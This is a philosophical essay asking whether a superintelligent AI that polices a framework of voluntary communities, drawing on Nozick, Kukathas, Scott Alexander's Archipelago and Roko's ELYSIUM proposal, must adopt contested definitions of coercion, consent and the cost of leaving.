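# The disputed value judgments of an AI that enforces a framework of voluntary communities

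## Voluntary communities and the AI that would guard them

A framework of voluntary communities is a political arrangement in which many different communities share a few common rules and people may move between them. One community might be devout, another socialist and a third capitalist. The common rules, which make up the framework itself, govern what communities may do to one another and to members who want to leave. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The political theorist Chandran Kukathas later described an archipelago of communities whose central authority leaves them alone even when some deny their members liberty, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote another version in 2014. A writer on the blog Survey & Range treats all three as reinventions of one idea and remarks that consent greatly complicates it.

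Somebody has to uphold the common rules. Nozick gives this job to a state with very few powers, and Alexander gives it to the wizard and the government the wizard sets up. Writers on artificial intelligence have since given it to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Whoever does the job is the enforcer, and has to decide, case by case, whether somebody has broken the rules.

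### Nozick's stable worlds

According to Essential Scholars (2023), a utopia would have to be the best world that everyone in it could live in together, but the world one person would most like is not exactly the one another would choose.

Nozick approaches this with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world, inhabitants included, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so each can stay or imagine another world and move there. If a man imagines a village in which everybody works for him, the villagers will imagine the same village without him and leave for it. A world lasts only if it is stable, meaning that none of its members can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would also be stable. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader takes stability to define utopia within the model, so that a world is a utopia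 if and only if it is stable.

The person who imagines a world may not specify what its inhabitants want, since he could otherwise stipulate that they all adore it. The definition is also circular, because it contains the word "stable". Nozick noticed this but did not pursue it, and Bader thinks the circularity is harmless. To test a world, one looks for a better one, then asks whether its inhabitants would leave for a still better and stable world, and so on. This sequence may have no end, so one cannot always write the condition out in full.

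In this model, the inhabitants judge by their own standards, and they judge only the institutions they live under. As a result, there will be as many utopias as there are kinds of people, and, as Bader admits, a utopian world could be miserable in every respect except its institutions.

Nobody can imagine a world into existence, so in real life associations stand in for worlds. These are the towns, communes and congregations that people found and join. An association is stable if no member would rather belong to another one that they believe to be stable. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (Thousand Nations, 2009) makes explicit that in the model, people can leave a world or found a new one without expense or hardship. Real people have houses, parents and a mother tongue, and they may stay because moving is too expensive or because somebody forces them to. Bader adds that they may also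 stay because they are mistaken about the alternatives, because their will is weak, or because they fail to coordinate, as when a whole group would gladly leave together but nobody will go first. If we judge associations only by whether their members stay, we can't distinguish a contented commune from a prison. Bader therefore tightens the test, so that stability shows an association is a utopia for its members only where nobody coerces them and they can move without expense or hardship.

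Even the tightened test doesn't take into account how a community came about. Bader points out that a community could pass even if its members had been forced to join or brainwashed into liking it, or if somebody had killed everyone who didn't like it. Nozick's theory of individual rights forbids all of this, but he meant his argument about utopia to stand without that theory. Anyone who guards such a world therefore has to find out why people stay and judge which reasons are acceptable.

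An AI guarding the framework would enforce its norms, but Nozick was not explicit about what they are. He equates the framework with what he calls the minimal state, yet he also wrote that it might have no central authority at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the framework keeps the peace among communities and protects their freedom to recruit and individuals' liberty to enter and leave. The encyclopedia's entry on Nozick has to presume that the norms are the minimal state's norms of personal freedom, property and contract, except where members give up some of those rights on joining a community, so a community inside the libertarian framework need not be libertarian.

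The framework needs some force behind it because of the people Nozick calls imperialistic utopians, who would make everybody live in one pattern. On Bader's reading, they may found a community and run it exactly as they like, and the framework stops them only from conquering their neighbours, which they will resent. Bader grants that every framework, including Nozick's, imposes its ideals on those who would have preferred a different one. But he claims that Nozick's can accommodate anyone's wishes about their own community, which is less than accommodating everyone's wishes about how the world should be.

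### The wizard and UniGov

Alexander published his version on the blog Slate Star Codex on 7 June 2014, and Slate Star Codex Abridged also carries the text as *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). The critic who posted *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, chose Alexander's post partly because it was one of the blog's defining pieces.

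Alexander begins with a problem in the liberal rule that people may do as they like so long as they harm nobody. If harm means only violence and theft, tobacco advertising is harmless, even though more people get cancer where the billboards stand. But if harm includes indirect damage to society, every faction can show that its opponents' way of life is harmful, and the old fights about whom to suppress resume. His solution is to let people separate. He imagines a wizard who reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives settle islands that allow only wholesome films, social-justice campaigners settle islands that ban slurs, and some people who want to lose weight settle one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. The colonists usually have a charter and invite only people who agree with it.

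The wizard does not want to rule, so he sets up a united government (UniGov). UniGov prevents war between the islands, limits damage that spills over between them, such as carbon emissions, and keeps out media that an island does not want. It also protects children's chance to leave and taxes people who move away to avoid paying for what they have received.

Alexander calls the children UniGov's most important task. His example is a daughter of conservative Christians who is an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and fly out free of charge. If anybody on her island uses "the slightest amount of coercion" to keep her, UniGov burns the city and salts its fields. This severe penalty depends on what counts as coercion, which Alexander illustrates (blocking her way, threatening her family) but doesn't define.

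He then says that free passage is not nearly enough, because an abused child may be too young to know that escape is possible, or may believe that she is evil for wanting it. A person has a formal right of exit when nobody uses force to stop her from leaving. She has an effective right of exit when she also has the knowledge, means and options that make leaving a real possibility. Nozick's imaginary inhabitants have both, because they can enter any better world they can imagine. Outside the model, a forty-year-old man with no money of his own, no schooling that an outside employer would recognise and no acquaintances outside his community has the formal right but may lack the effective one. An enforcer that protects formal exit has to prevent communities from keeping people in by force, whereas one that protects effective exit will also monitor what children are taught and who controls the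 savings.

Alexander nonetheless writes that, apart from the children and the taxes, UniGov "does very very little", and he argues that libertarians, conservatives and leftists could each see their own utopia in the archipelago. In other words, he thinks its rules are mostly thin, meaning that people with very different values can accept them. A thick rule presupposes a particular view of what is good or right. The ban on invading the neighbours is about as thin as a political rule can be. The requirement that every child receive a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" is harder to classify, because somebody at UniGov has to decide which views count as brainwashing.

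### A guardian that nobody can resist

The wizard is a convenient character because he could strike down any warmonger, has no ambitions of his own, and nobody asks how he came to be that way. Few human authorities are so powerful and so uninterested in using their power for themselves. A human authority strong enough to overrule every community is a danger to all of them, but if it is too weak, it cannot help a frightened girl leave when her family wants to stop her.

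A superintelligence is attractive in this role because its strength would not depend on the support of any community it polices, and its designers might, in principle, give it no aim except to uphold the framework. Whether anyone could build such a system and rely on it to keep to that aim is a large, separate problem. If it worked, it could defeat any army, observe thousands of communities at once, notice threats made in private homes, predict how a contract was likely to turn out for the person about to sign it, and find transport and a home for anyone who left. It could probably also change what people want, which gives Bader's point about brainwashed contentment more practical importance.

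*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), posted to LessWrong on 16 October 2024 with a link to a longer essay, would have AI run the whole arrangement. It goes further than islands and gives every person a utopia of their own. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An extrapolated volition is, roughly, what somebody would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Each person has an AI Advocate that acts on these wishes and builds the utopia, under a few baseline rules that apply to everyone. Roko's examples are a rule against unwanted torture, "even if the torturer enjoys it", and rules against using one's utopia as a weapon. Other AIs check for aggression. In the discussion under the post, Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would hide one utopia from another except for set tests, such as whether torture is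 going on inside. He left open who would write the baseline rules, but mentioned an initial AI-assisted negotiation as one possibility. He expected little need for policing because he thought most human conflict comes from living close together.

In a reply to Roko, Thomas Cederborg assumed perfect enforcement and still found a way around the rules. In his example, Bob wants an ethical AI to create his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. He considers Steve, who lives in a different utopia, a heretic. Bob's Advocate may create new minds only if they enthusiastically consent to their creation, and it may not torture them. So it designs a mind that Steve would regard as a version of himself, which welcomes its own creation as a moral duty and then suffers horribly from entirely internal causes. This breaks no rule, but Steve finds the result horrific. Roko answered that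 a cosmic block should keep Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. On harm to consenting people more generally, he conceded that he saw no neat boundary, but thought informed consent was the neatest available. The case is outlandish and may never come up, but it doesn't depend on weak enforcement. It arises from what the rules mean by "consent" and "torture".

### Five terms and a claim about them

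An AI that enforces a framework of voluntary communities would have to apply at least five such terms, all familiar from everyday life.

The framework forbids coercion. A father who tells his grown-up son that he will leave him nothing if the son marries outside the faith may be coercing him, or may only be deciding what to do with his own money. Voluntary consent entitles a community to hold its members to its rules. If a woman with rent due and a single job offer signs a contract she dislikes, people who agree on every fact about her situation can disagree about whether she signed voluntarily.

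Consent also requires adequate information. The enforcer has to decide how much a member must know about life elsewhere before her staying counts as a choice, just as one can ask how much of the surveyor's report a house buyer must have understood before the sale binds him.

The fourth term is the fair resource baseline. A baseline is the situation against which someone is judged to be better or worse off. Suppose a child grows up in a town where every plot of land already has an owner. She is richer than she would be in a wilderness but poorer than she would be with an equal share of the land, so whether the owners owe her anything may depend on the baseline. The last term is the acceptable cost of leaving. Few people object when a tenant who breaks a lease loses his deposit, but how large could the deposit be before he was no longer free to move out?

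A term is contestable if disagreement about it persists among informed and reasonable people. Many other disagreements end once people have the facts. If a son says his father threatened him and the father denies it, a letter in the father's handwriting settles the matter, but it may not help settle whether such a threat is coercion.

The claim at issue is that an enforcer cannot police the framework until it has fixed a meaning for each of these five terms, and that each term has several defensible meanings that lead to opposite verdicts on the same case. According to the claim, the chosen meanings would together form a thick and contestable system of values, and the enforcer, which no community can resist, would impose that system on all of them.

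## Kukathas's minimal authority

Kukathas's common authority does less than Nozick's or Alexander's. Alexander's UniGov would burn a city for holding a daughter against her will, whereas in one version of Kukathas's theory no outsider may use force to free her. If any framework could avoid disputed value judgments, it would probably be Kukathas's.

### Conscience, association and exit

Kukathas starts from the fact that people disagree about how to live. They need authorities to settle their disputes, but no authority has perfect access to the truth. He puts freedom of conscience at the centre of liberalism in *O arquipélago liberal* (1998), an outline of his theory in Portuguese translation. This means that nobody should have to act in a way they believe is wrong. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review of Kukathas's main book, Norton explains that people feel anguish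 when they act against their conscience, and that some would rather die than do so.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. This freedom protects conscience, because people who want to hold all their goods in common can found a community with others who want the same, and anyone who cannot accept its rules can leave. Norton remarks that freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom. A monk who has taken a vow of silence has little use for free speech, but he needed freedom of association to join the monastery.

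The communities owe one another only toleration, which for Kukathas requires little more than indifference. People may despise their neighbours and refuse to talk to them, so long as they put up with them. By this standard, a society can be liberal even if every community in it is intolerant, provided that dissenters can leave. They can do so only if some other community is willing to accept them and the wider society's legal and political institutions do not recognise any group's authority to forbid them to leave.

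The Canadian theorist Will Kymlicka, Kukathas's main opponent, also values toleration, but only so far as it supports autonomy, a person's ability to examine and revise her own aims. He would not tolerate a group that denied girls an education. Kukathas answers that the majority in an intolerant group has a conscience too. If the elders sincerely believe that it is a sin to eat with an apostate, ordering them to eat with him would violate their conscience, just as ordering him to recant would violate his. Kukathas concludes only that nobody may override another person's conscience and that everybody may leave.

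Letting people separate does not settle who has to leave or what they may take with them. Suppose a congregation splits over a new prayer book and both halves claim the chapel. Kukathas would have them separate, but he also holds, in a passage that Baccarini and Perhat (2021) quote in *Living According to Conscience*, that fundamental right cannot settle the terms of separation, because what is right is itself in dispute. In 1998 he left claims to property to the circumstances of each case. Whoever awards the chapel still needs a view about who owns what.

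Kukathas's example of Fatima shows how little he requires for freedom. Fatima lives in a village where her role is to be a wife and mother. She has accepted this life and does not want another, and nobody would stop her if she tried to leave. Kukathas counts her as free even if she does not know that she could leave. She may reject her life, he writes, "but she may not choose at all and still remain free".

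The other example is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia. He knows little beyond his district and may be unable to evaluate his beliefs. But he is comfortable and has a family, friends, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests he may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his view of the world. If so, an enforcer that sent teachers to broaden his mind could make him worse off.

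Both of these people are content. Baccarini and Perhat object that Fatima's contentment makes her an unusually favourable case, and they contrast her with Meliha, who hates her life and stays only because she has never heard of an alternative. The fisherman may be better off without the teachers, but he might have a son who would want to be an engineer if he knew that engineers existed. Calling Fatima free is also a judgment about adequate information, because it assumes that a person needs none to be free to leave.

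### A sea without a commander

Kukathas compares society to an archipelago, in which communities are islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Ships travel between the islands, conventions govern conduct at sea, and some powers deal with pirates. He calls this a "society of societies" that no single authority created or controls. In Big Think's *Plato and Hobbes*, he objects to Plato's comparison of society to a ship because the people aboard cannot get off and have to trust a captain.

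Kukathas's real-life model is the society of states. No government stands above the others, and most states do not recognise another state's right to keep its nationals in against their will. He concedes that many states claim that right anyway, and that strict immigration controls weaken the norm in practice, since people gain little from being allowed to leave if no other country will admit them.

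Kukathas writes of a "framework of law" and "minimal rules of confederation", and in *The Liberal Archipelago* he describes the more minimal kind of liberal state as an umpire. He does not call the common authority an umbrella in his 1998 outline, in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism* (1998), or in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009). That word would also suggest something above the communities, whereas a description of *The Liberal Archipelago* on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site presents political society as an "association of associations" that is itself only one association among others.

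In *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, Kukathas describes a state that should be concerned only with order or peace, and indifferent to whether a culture survives or which groups deserve official recognition. He thinks attempts to recognise groups usually make their conflicts worse. For example, in 1993 two groups of immigrants in Australia disagreed about who could call themselves Macedonian, and the dispute turned violent when the government ruled on the question.

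Kukathas admits that no state is strictly neutral. Every state has to use some language and observe some holidays, and the majority's culture will tend to absorb smaller ones. He compares these features to the colour of a building's frame. The frame must have some colour, but it would hold up the building in any other. The comparison fits holidays better than it fits the meaning of coercion, because a state that changed its definition of coercion would protect different people.

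### The Federation and the Union

In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, Kukathas asks what kind of society would follow from libertarian principles and imagines two, the Federation of Liberty and the Union of Liberty. Both condemn aggression, meaning that nobody may be the first to use or threaten physical violence against another's person or property. In both, people own their bodies and any unused natural resources they are the first to transform by their labour. The two societies differ in how they treat people who reject these principles.

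In the Federation, libertarians leave such people alone unless those people attack. A community may therefore abolish private property, punish dissent or stop its members from leaving. Outsiders may broadcast news of a freer life across the border but may not force the rulers to let the signal through. Kukathas extends the principle to people who inherit their parents' debts, and even to people who are literally slaves. He accepts that the Federation might contain nobody who believes in libertarian principles.

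None of this gives groups any rights over their members. If a slave escapes and finds shelter elsewhere, nobody has to send him back. But while he is still inside the group, no outsider may go in to get him out.

Kukathas considers one way around this, which is for a victim to appoint an agent. Since the victim may defend himself, an agent acting for him could break down the door without being an aggressor. But this does not help people who cannot get a message out, because would-be agents may not force their way in to find out who wants rescuing.

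A superintelligent enforcer might change this part of the argument. If it could tell from outside that a man in a locked barn wanted to be free, it could act for him without first searching the barn. Somebody would then have to decide whether secret surveillance is aggression, and whether a wish he never expressed counts as appointing an agent.

In the Union, nobody may opt out of the ban on aggression. People can live in a commune or under strict religious rules, but only if they have explicitly given up the liberties they lack there. Kukathas suggests that this might rule out the Hutterites, a Christian group whose members have no property of their own, because the group also restricts movement and worship and does not make members aware that they may reject their membership. A province could not impose tariffs, ban drugs or require a particular kind of schooling.

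The Union's standard is difficult to apply to children, since parents restrict them constantly and seldom ask for their consent. Some parents circumcise their children, and others refuse them vaccines or blood transfusions. Communities also disagree about when childhood ends. Even an adult's consent may not be enough. Kukathas thinks that a man who sells himself into slavery may still refuse to work, though he would then owe his buyer compensation.

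The Union therefore has to decide what liberty requires, and Kukathas argues that it can have "only one authoritative understanding of liberty". If each community judged itself, a community of slaveholders could declare that it respected liberty, and the Union would become the Federation again. So outsiders must have the power to intervene. But if any outsider could decide when to intervene, the Union would no longer be a society under law. It needs a law that sets standards for every community, and a court with final authority to decide when a community has broken that law and who may intervene.

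Kukathas predicts that the most powerful groups will probably capture this court. They will try to influence how it interprets liberty and whom it authorises to use force, and everyone else will have to live under its rulings, including libertarians who understand liberty differently. His only evidence is the groups' incentive to capture the court, which is strong because its rulings bind everyone.

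A weaker authority can also be captured. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas expects the majority and the powerful to press a state that is only an umpire to impose more substantive standards. A weak authority still has the advantage that whoever captures it gains less.

If the court were an AI, capture would probably happen earlier. Powerful groups could not bribe or threaten a superintelligence that worked as intended, but they could fight over its instructions before anybody switched it on, and the winners might never have to fight for control again.

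Kukathas sees no third option and chooses the Federation. He acknowledges that the best argument against it is that it may tolerate slavery, which the Union would prohibit. He chooses it mainly because he thinks nobody should hold a power of final appeal from which no dissent is possible. People in the Federation may be enormously powerful, but none of them has authority over all the others. He adds that a power set up to do good may not do it. The constitution he calls the most libertarian the world has known coexisted with slavery, and the most notable defender of such a union, evidently Abraham Lincoln, was prepared to preserve slavery rather than lose the union. Kukathas calls the choice unhappy and his defence of it incomplete.

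These historical examples weaken the case for the Union more than they strengthen the case for the Federation. A slave gains little from knowing that his master has no authority on the next island. But the objection to a final court would apply to a superintelligent enforcer even if nobody had captured it and it always ruled honestly, because dissenters would have no island beyond its reach.

### What the common authority may stop

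Kukathas's texts differ on what the common authority enforces. Suppose a community locks a man in a barn because he has tried to leave. According to Baccarini and Perhat, Kukathas's *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) backs up the freedom to leave with bans on slavery and physical coercion, so the man's captors have broken the rules. Under the 1998 outline, the wider society must not recognise their authority to keep him. That would stop a court from sending him back if he escaped, but it does not obviously require anyone to free him. Kukathas also says in the outline that one cannot settle definitively when outsiders may intervene on humanitarian grounds.

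Fagan, in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* (2006), interprets *The Liberal Archipelago* to mean that communities should be tolerated only so long as they do not hinder members from leaving. On that reading, the captors have lost their claim to toleration. The Federation lets them keep the man because its rules forbid only aggression between communities. If the state's job is to preserve order or peace, as in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, the answer may depend on whether a quiet imprisonment disturbs the peace.

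Some of this variation arises because Kukathas has different aims in different works. In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, he works out what follows from libertarian axioms, whereas elsewhere he defends a theory of liberalism. But he also recommends the Federation, so an AI instructed to follow Kukathas would have to choose between versions of his view before it could decide whether to free the man.

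Children have the weakest protection. In a passage from 2002 that Baccarini and Perhat quote, Kukathas admits that his liberal order could include female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and the physical oppression of women. It would leave many vulnerable people, "and particularly children, at the mercy of their groups". He finds this troubling but accepts it because he does not want states to decide what is morally right in a society where people hold different ethical standards.

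This admission is hard to reconcile with the ban on physical coercion that Baccarini and Perhat find in the 1992 article. To keep both, one would have to say that holding a girl down and cutting her is not physical coercion, or that the ban does not cover children. Kukathas also denies that his position entitles parents to kill their children. Few people would disagree, but the common authority then has to decide which lesser harms to permit. Norton, who agrees with Kukathas that illiberal groups deserve toleration, would have the state intervene at a much lower level of harm and let it remove children whose parents fail to meet minimal standards of care, which his enforcer would have to define.

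### The objection to Nozick's framework

In *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* (2012), Kukathas rejects Nozick's claim that the framework for utopia is equivalent to the minimal state. He thinks people could achieve Nozick's kind of utopia only outside a state.

Mark Friedman, who defends Nozick in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, sets out Kukathas's reasons. A state has to collect taxes, which could destroy communities that produce no significant surplus. A state that protects the right to leave must also decide how easy to make it. Kukathas concludes that the state "will never be merely a framework", because it offers people a way of life of its own and has the force to tax and restructure society in its own interests.

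Friedman replies that Nozick defended the minimal state by arguing that it would arise without anyone doing anything wrong, not by claiming that it works better than anarchy. Nozick argued that people who generally respected one another's rights would pay associations to protect them, and that one association would come to dominate and become a minimal state. If Nozick is right, the behaviour of actual states does not count against the ideal one. Friedman adds that he knows of no place where an orderly anarchy now protects people's rights.

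This is a good reply to the complaint that states serve themselves, and an AI with no aim except to uphold the framework might avoid that fault entirely. But the reply does not address how easy leaving should be, which even a selfless state would have to decide. The state could stop a community from locking its members in, pay their fare to another community, or find them jobs there, and each step demands more of other people than the one before. The Federation avoids this decision only because it does not protect exit at all.

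## Why an enforcer cannot leave its terms undefined

Kukathas's Federation and Union share a definition of aggression, but it doesn't settle who may use force on a stranger's behalf, or always settle who has done wrong. Some of the unfree people in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* are labourers who borrowed on punitive terms and will never finish repaying their loans. Kukathas suggests that the lenders' monopoly "in a sense" forced them to accept those terms, even if no lender used violence.

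If a written definition leaves this much open, an enforcer might seem better off with none, dealing with complaints as they arrive. The argument that this would not keep it out of disputes about values has four premises:

1. The enforcer answers some complaints with force and leaves others alone.
2. Rival definitions of its terms give opposite answers to some complaints.
3. Whatever the enforcer does about such a complaint, doing nothing included, fits one definition and not the other.
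4. The rival definitions rest on values about which reasonable people disagree.

If all four are true, the enforcer takes a side in a dispute about values through its pattern of responses, even if nobody writes down a definition.

### Three complaints from one island

Suppose three people want to leave an island, and each complains to the enforcer about being coerced. The elders threatened to beat a weaver if she boards the ferry. They told a baker that if he leaves, nobody on the island, including his children, will ever speak to him again. Guards seized a truck driver on the dock and held him for an hour, until he handed over the keys to the community's truck.

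Under the force definition, a community coerces a member if it uses or threatens physical force against him as he tries to leave. Under the options definition, it coerces him if it leaves him no tolerable way to leave. Philosophers have proposed subtler definitions, but choosing between these two is enough to change which complaints hold. The weaver has a case under both. The baker has one only under the options definition, assuming that losing one's children is intolerable. The driver has one only under the force definition, because he can easily leave by giving back keys that were never his.

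| What the enforcer treats as coercion | Weaver | Baker | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical force (the force definition) | Acts | Does nothing | Acts |
| Having no tolerable way to leave (the options definition) | Acts | Acts | Does nothing |
| Only what is coercion under both definitions | Acts | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Anything that is coercion under either definition | Acts | Acts | Acts |

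The responses of an enforcer with no official definition would still match one of these rows, unless it abandoned the weaver, which neither definition allows. People could work out which row by watching those responses. They couldn't work out its whole definition, since many definitions agree about these three people and differ about a fourth, but they would learn more from its response to each new complaint.

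An enforcer that acts only where both definitions agree favours the accused community, because it does nothing whenever the definitions conflict. It may look neutral because nobody objects to its interventions, even though the baker objects when it fails to act. One could defend the policy by arguing that wrongly using force is worse than wrongly failing to act, or, as Kukathas does, that a central power is dangerous. But these are reasons for favouring the community, and the baker can dispute them.

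The third premise is slightly too strong, because the enforcer could compromise. It might order the elders to let the baker's children write to him once a month. This is meddling under the force definition and may be far too little under the options definition. The compromise falls between the two, but it still reflects a view about how much the elders owe the baker. Tossing a coin would give both sides an equal chance, but it would also rescue one baker and ignore another with an identical complaint, which neither definition permits.

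### Is doing nothing a judgment?

The enforcer could say that shunning is none of its business and that it has no opinion on whether the elders coerced the baker. Courts do something similar when they dismiss a case outside their jurisdiction without deciding who should have won.

This is partly right, since an enforcer can decline to act and still believe that someone did wrong. Kukathas calls the Federation's slaves unfree but still forbids outsiders to use force to get them out. He has decided which wrongs justify force. An enforcer needs some such rule to separate its own business from everyone else's, and the rule determines who gets help, just as a definition of coercion would. If shunning is outside the enforcer's jurisdiction, the baker gets no help, just as if it had ruled against him.

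The comparison with a neighbour also fails because an enforcer has to respond when other people use force. Suppose the driver's sister arrives while the guards are holding him and breaks down the door with a crowbar, and the elders complain about her. If the enforcer stops her, it has used force on the guards' behalf. If it lets her through, it has treated her as a rescuer, which makes sense only if the guards were in the wrong. It could ignore both complaints, but then whoever is stronger wins, and it has stopped keeping the peace on that dock.

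An enforcer can therefore decline to say whether something is coercion, but it must still decide whether force is permissible in response, at least while it claims to control the use of force between communities.

### Vague standards

Human courts manage with vague words. They hold people liable for carelessness without a complete list of careless acts, and perhaps an enforcer could handle coercion the same way.

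The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated how such words work with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates counts as one. Every general word has plain cases, as well as cases that resemble the plain ones in some ways and differ in others. Hart (1961) calls this feature of rules their open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. An official who faces an unclear case has to ask whether it resembles the plain ones closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart holds that the answer is in effect a choice, though it need not be arbitrary.

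His example is an electric toy car. The people who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over ordinary traffic, but if they never thought about toy cars, they had not decided whether quiet was worth more than a child's fun. The official who rules on the toy has to decide this, and the decision makes the rule's aim more definite and settles part of what "vehicle" means in it. In the same way, an enforcer that refuses to define coercion still partly defines it by ruling on the baker.

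An enforcer given examples instead of definitions would still have to decide what its terms mean. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out which details to copy, such as which hand to use or whether he may put the hat back on later. An AI trained on thousands of past rulings, with no definition, would be in the boy's position. It would have to treat some features of those rulings as important and others as accidental, and that choice would decide the next case.

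Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that the difference is whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to tell in advance what is required. A superintelligence could change this by judging every complaint individually with almost no effort, and the elders could ask beforehand how it would rule if they shunned the baker. The standard would then work much like a rule, because the enforcer's answers would gradually disclose its definition.

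An enforcer still has a good reason not to fix every meaning at the start. Hart warns that if officials freeze a definition, they settle future questions "in the dark", before they know what the cases will be like. Because "we are men, not gods", he writes, human lawmakers can't foresee everything that will happen, and so they haven't fully decided what they want.

A superintelligence might come close to escaping Hart's first handicap by foreseeing the toy car and a thousand varieties of shunning, and having a rule ready for each. But somebody would still have to weigh the child's fun against the quiet before the case arose. More precise language wouldn't help much either. In *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Bix (1991) reads Hart's case for judicial discretion as mainly a policy argument that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves them discretion, and denies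 that Hart based it on the nature of language. An enforcer could reject that policy and apply its first definition mechanically forever, but it would then be choosing predictability over getting the baker's case right.

### How often would the definitions conflict?

The argument needs only one disputed complaint, but the argument would matter little if disputes were rare and trivial. Hart thinks general rules work smoothly in ordinary cases, which are the great majority. His clearest example is the rule against killing, which is so serious that it nearly always outweighs everything else. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to state. If coercion were like killing, the enforcer would deal mostly with clear cases like that of the weavers.

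The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, was more sceptical. Schauer (2008) reports in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller used a counterexample to argue that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome. If Fuller was right, even the weaver's case depends on something besides the word "coercion", such as the purpose of forbidding it. This need not produce many disputes, because people who share that purpose will still agree about the weaver.

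But disputes may be more common in a framework than in a single country. For Hart, a case is plain because people generally agree about how to apply the word, and these communities live apart because they disagree about how to live. Communities will also adapt. Elders who learn that the enforcer punishes beatings but ignores shunning have a reason to switch to shunning. As the enforcer gets better at preventing plain coercion, a larger share of the remaining complaints will be like the baker's. Nobody has run such a framework, so this is only a guess based on incentives.

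Some choices of definition are harmless. Hart remarks that it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, so long as there is a rule. If a community may ask for a month's notice before a member leaves, the enforcer has to decide whether a month means thirty days or thirty-one, but nobody's deepest convictions depend on the answer. The fourth premise is false for definitions like that, so its support has to come from cases like the baker's.

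### Contested or only confused

The best-known account of why some disputes over words never end is the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie argues that nobody can properly use concepts such as art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life without entering "endless disputes about their proper uses". He holds that people can sustain these disputes with respectable arguments, but that no argument will resolve them.

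He explains this with an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on bowling fast and another on bowling straight, while others work on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions and can point to real merits in its play, but no general principle ranks speed against direction. Reasons still count, because a brilliant display of fast bowling may justifiably convert a wavering supporter of the straight bowlers and shake the others without converting them.

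Gallie sets seven conditions for such a concept. It must name a valued achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently. The achievement may develop in ways nobody can predict. Each side must know that others contest its use of the concept. All sides must trace their use back to an exemplar they all respect, such as a great team of the past, and it must be plausible that their competition helps sustain or improve the exemplar's achievement.

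Coercion fits this description badly. Calling something coercion accuses somebody rather than crediting them with an achievement, and there is no original example of coercion that all sides revere and hope to emulate. The idea of a fair share of resources fits better. Gallie finds two rival accounts of social justice, one on which people receive what they merit and another on which everyone who co-operates is assured of the necessities of a worthwhile life. But Evnine (2014) cautions in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* that people sometimes assume uncritically that most political and ethical concepts are of Gallie's kind.

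Two of Gallie's critics, Ernest Gellner and John Gray, doubted that anyone could distinguish an essentially contested concept from a merely confused one. Evnine gives the example of two people arguing about conservatism. One thinks it is about not rushing into social change, and the other thinks it is about protecting individuals from government. If they gave these two things different names, they might have nothing left to argue about.

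Evnine defends Gallie by emphasising the shared exemplar. The Christian right and the Christian left in America can't simply adopt different names, because each claims to be the true heir of the same tradition. This account is plausible for Christianity, but it does little to explain disputes over coercion, because nobody claims to be the heir of a tradition of coercion. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie's thesis, judges that attempts to make a firm case for the existence of such concepts have "arguably failed". He looks for the source of the disputes in how people use concepts to persuade one another, rather than in a special structure of the concepts.

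The fourth premise doesn't depend on Gallie's theory, because the enforcer would face the same problem even if Gellner and Gray were right. Suppose the islanders avoid confusion by using "forcing" for what the guards did to the driver and "cornering" for what the elders did to the baker. Everybody now agrees that the baker was cornered and not forced. But he still wants help, and the enforcer, unlike two philosophers discussing the case, can't stop at agreeing on the words. It has to decide whether cornering justifies the use of force. Someone who thinks a parent's bond with his children matters most may say yes, while someone who thinks people must be free to choose whom they speak to may say no. Gallie makes the related point that practical life often prevents people from staying uncommitted.

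Part of the disagreement about the baker may be factual. People may differ about how badly shunning hurts those who leave, or how many children later defy the ban, and a superintelligence could probably find out. If shunned people nearly always recovered within a year, some supporters of the options definition might decide that the baker had a tolerable way to leave after all. Others would still object to elders turning children against their father.

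### What superintelligence changes

A human sheriff who polices forty islands with one boat might do nothing for the baker because he has never heard of him or is busy with a murder. His inaction therefore reveals little about what he counts as coercion. A superintelligence that monitored every island would have known about the elders' threat as they made it and could have intervened the same afternoon. Anyone who saw it do nothing could reasonably infer that it had decided not to act.

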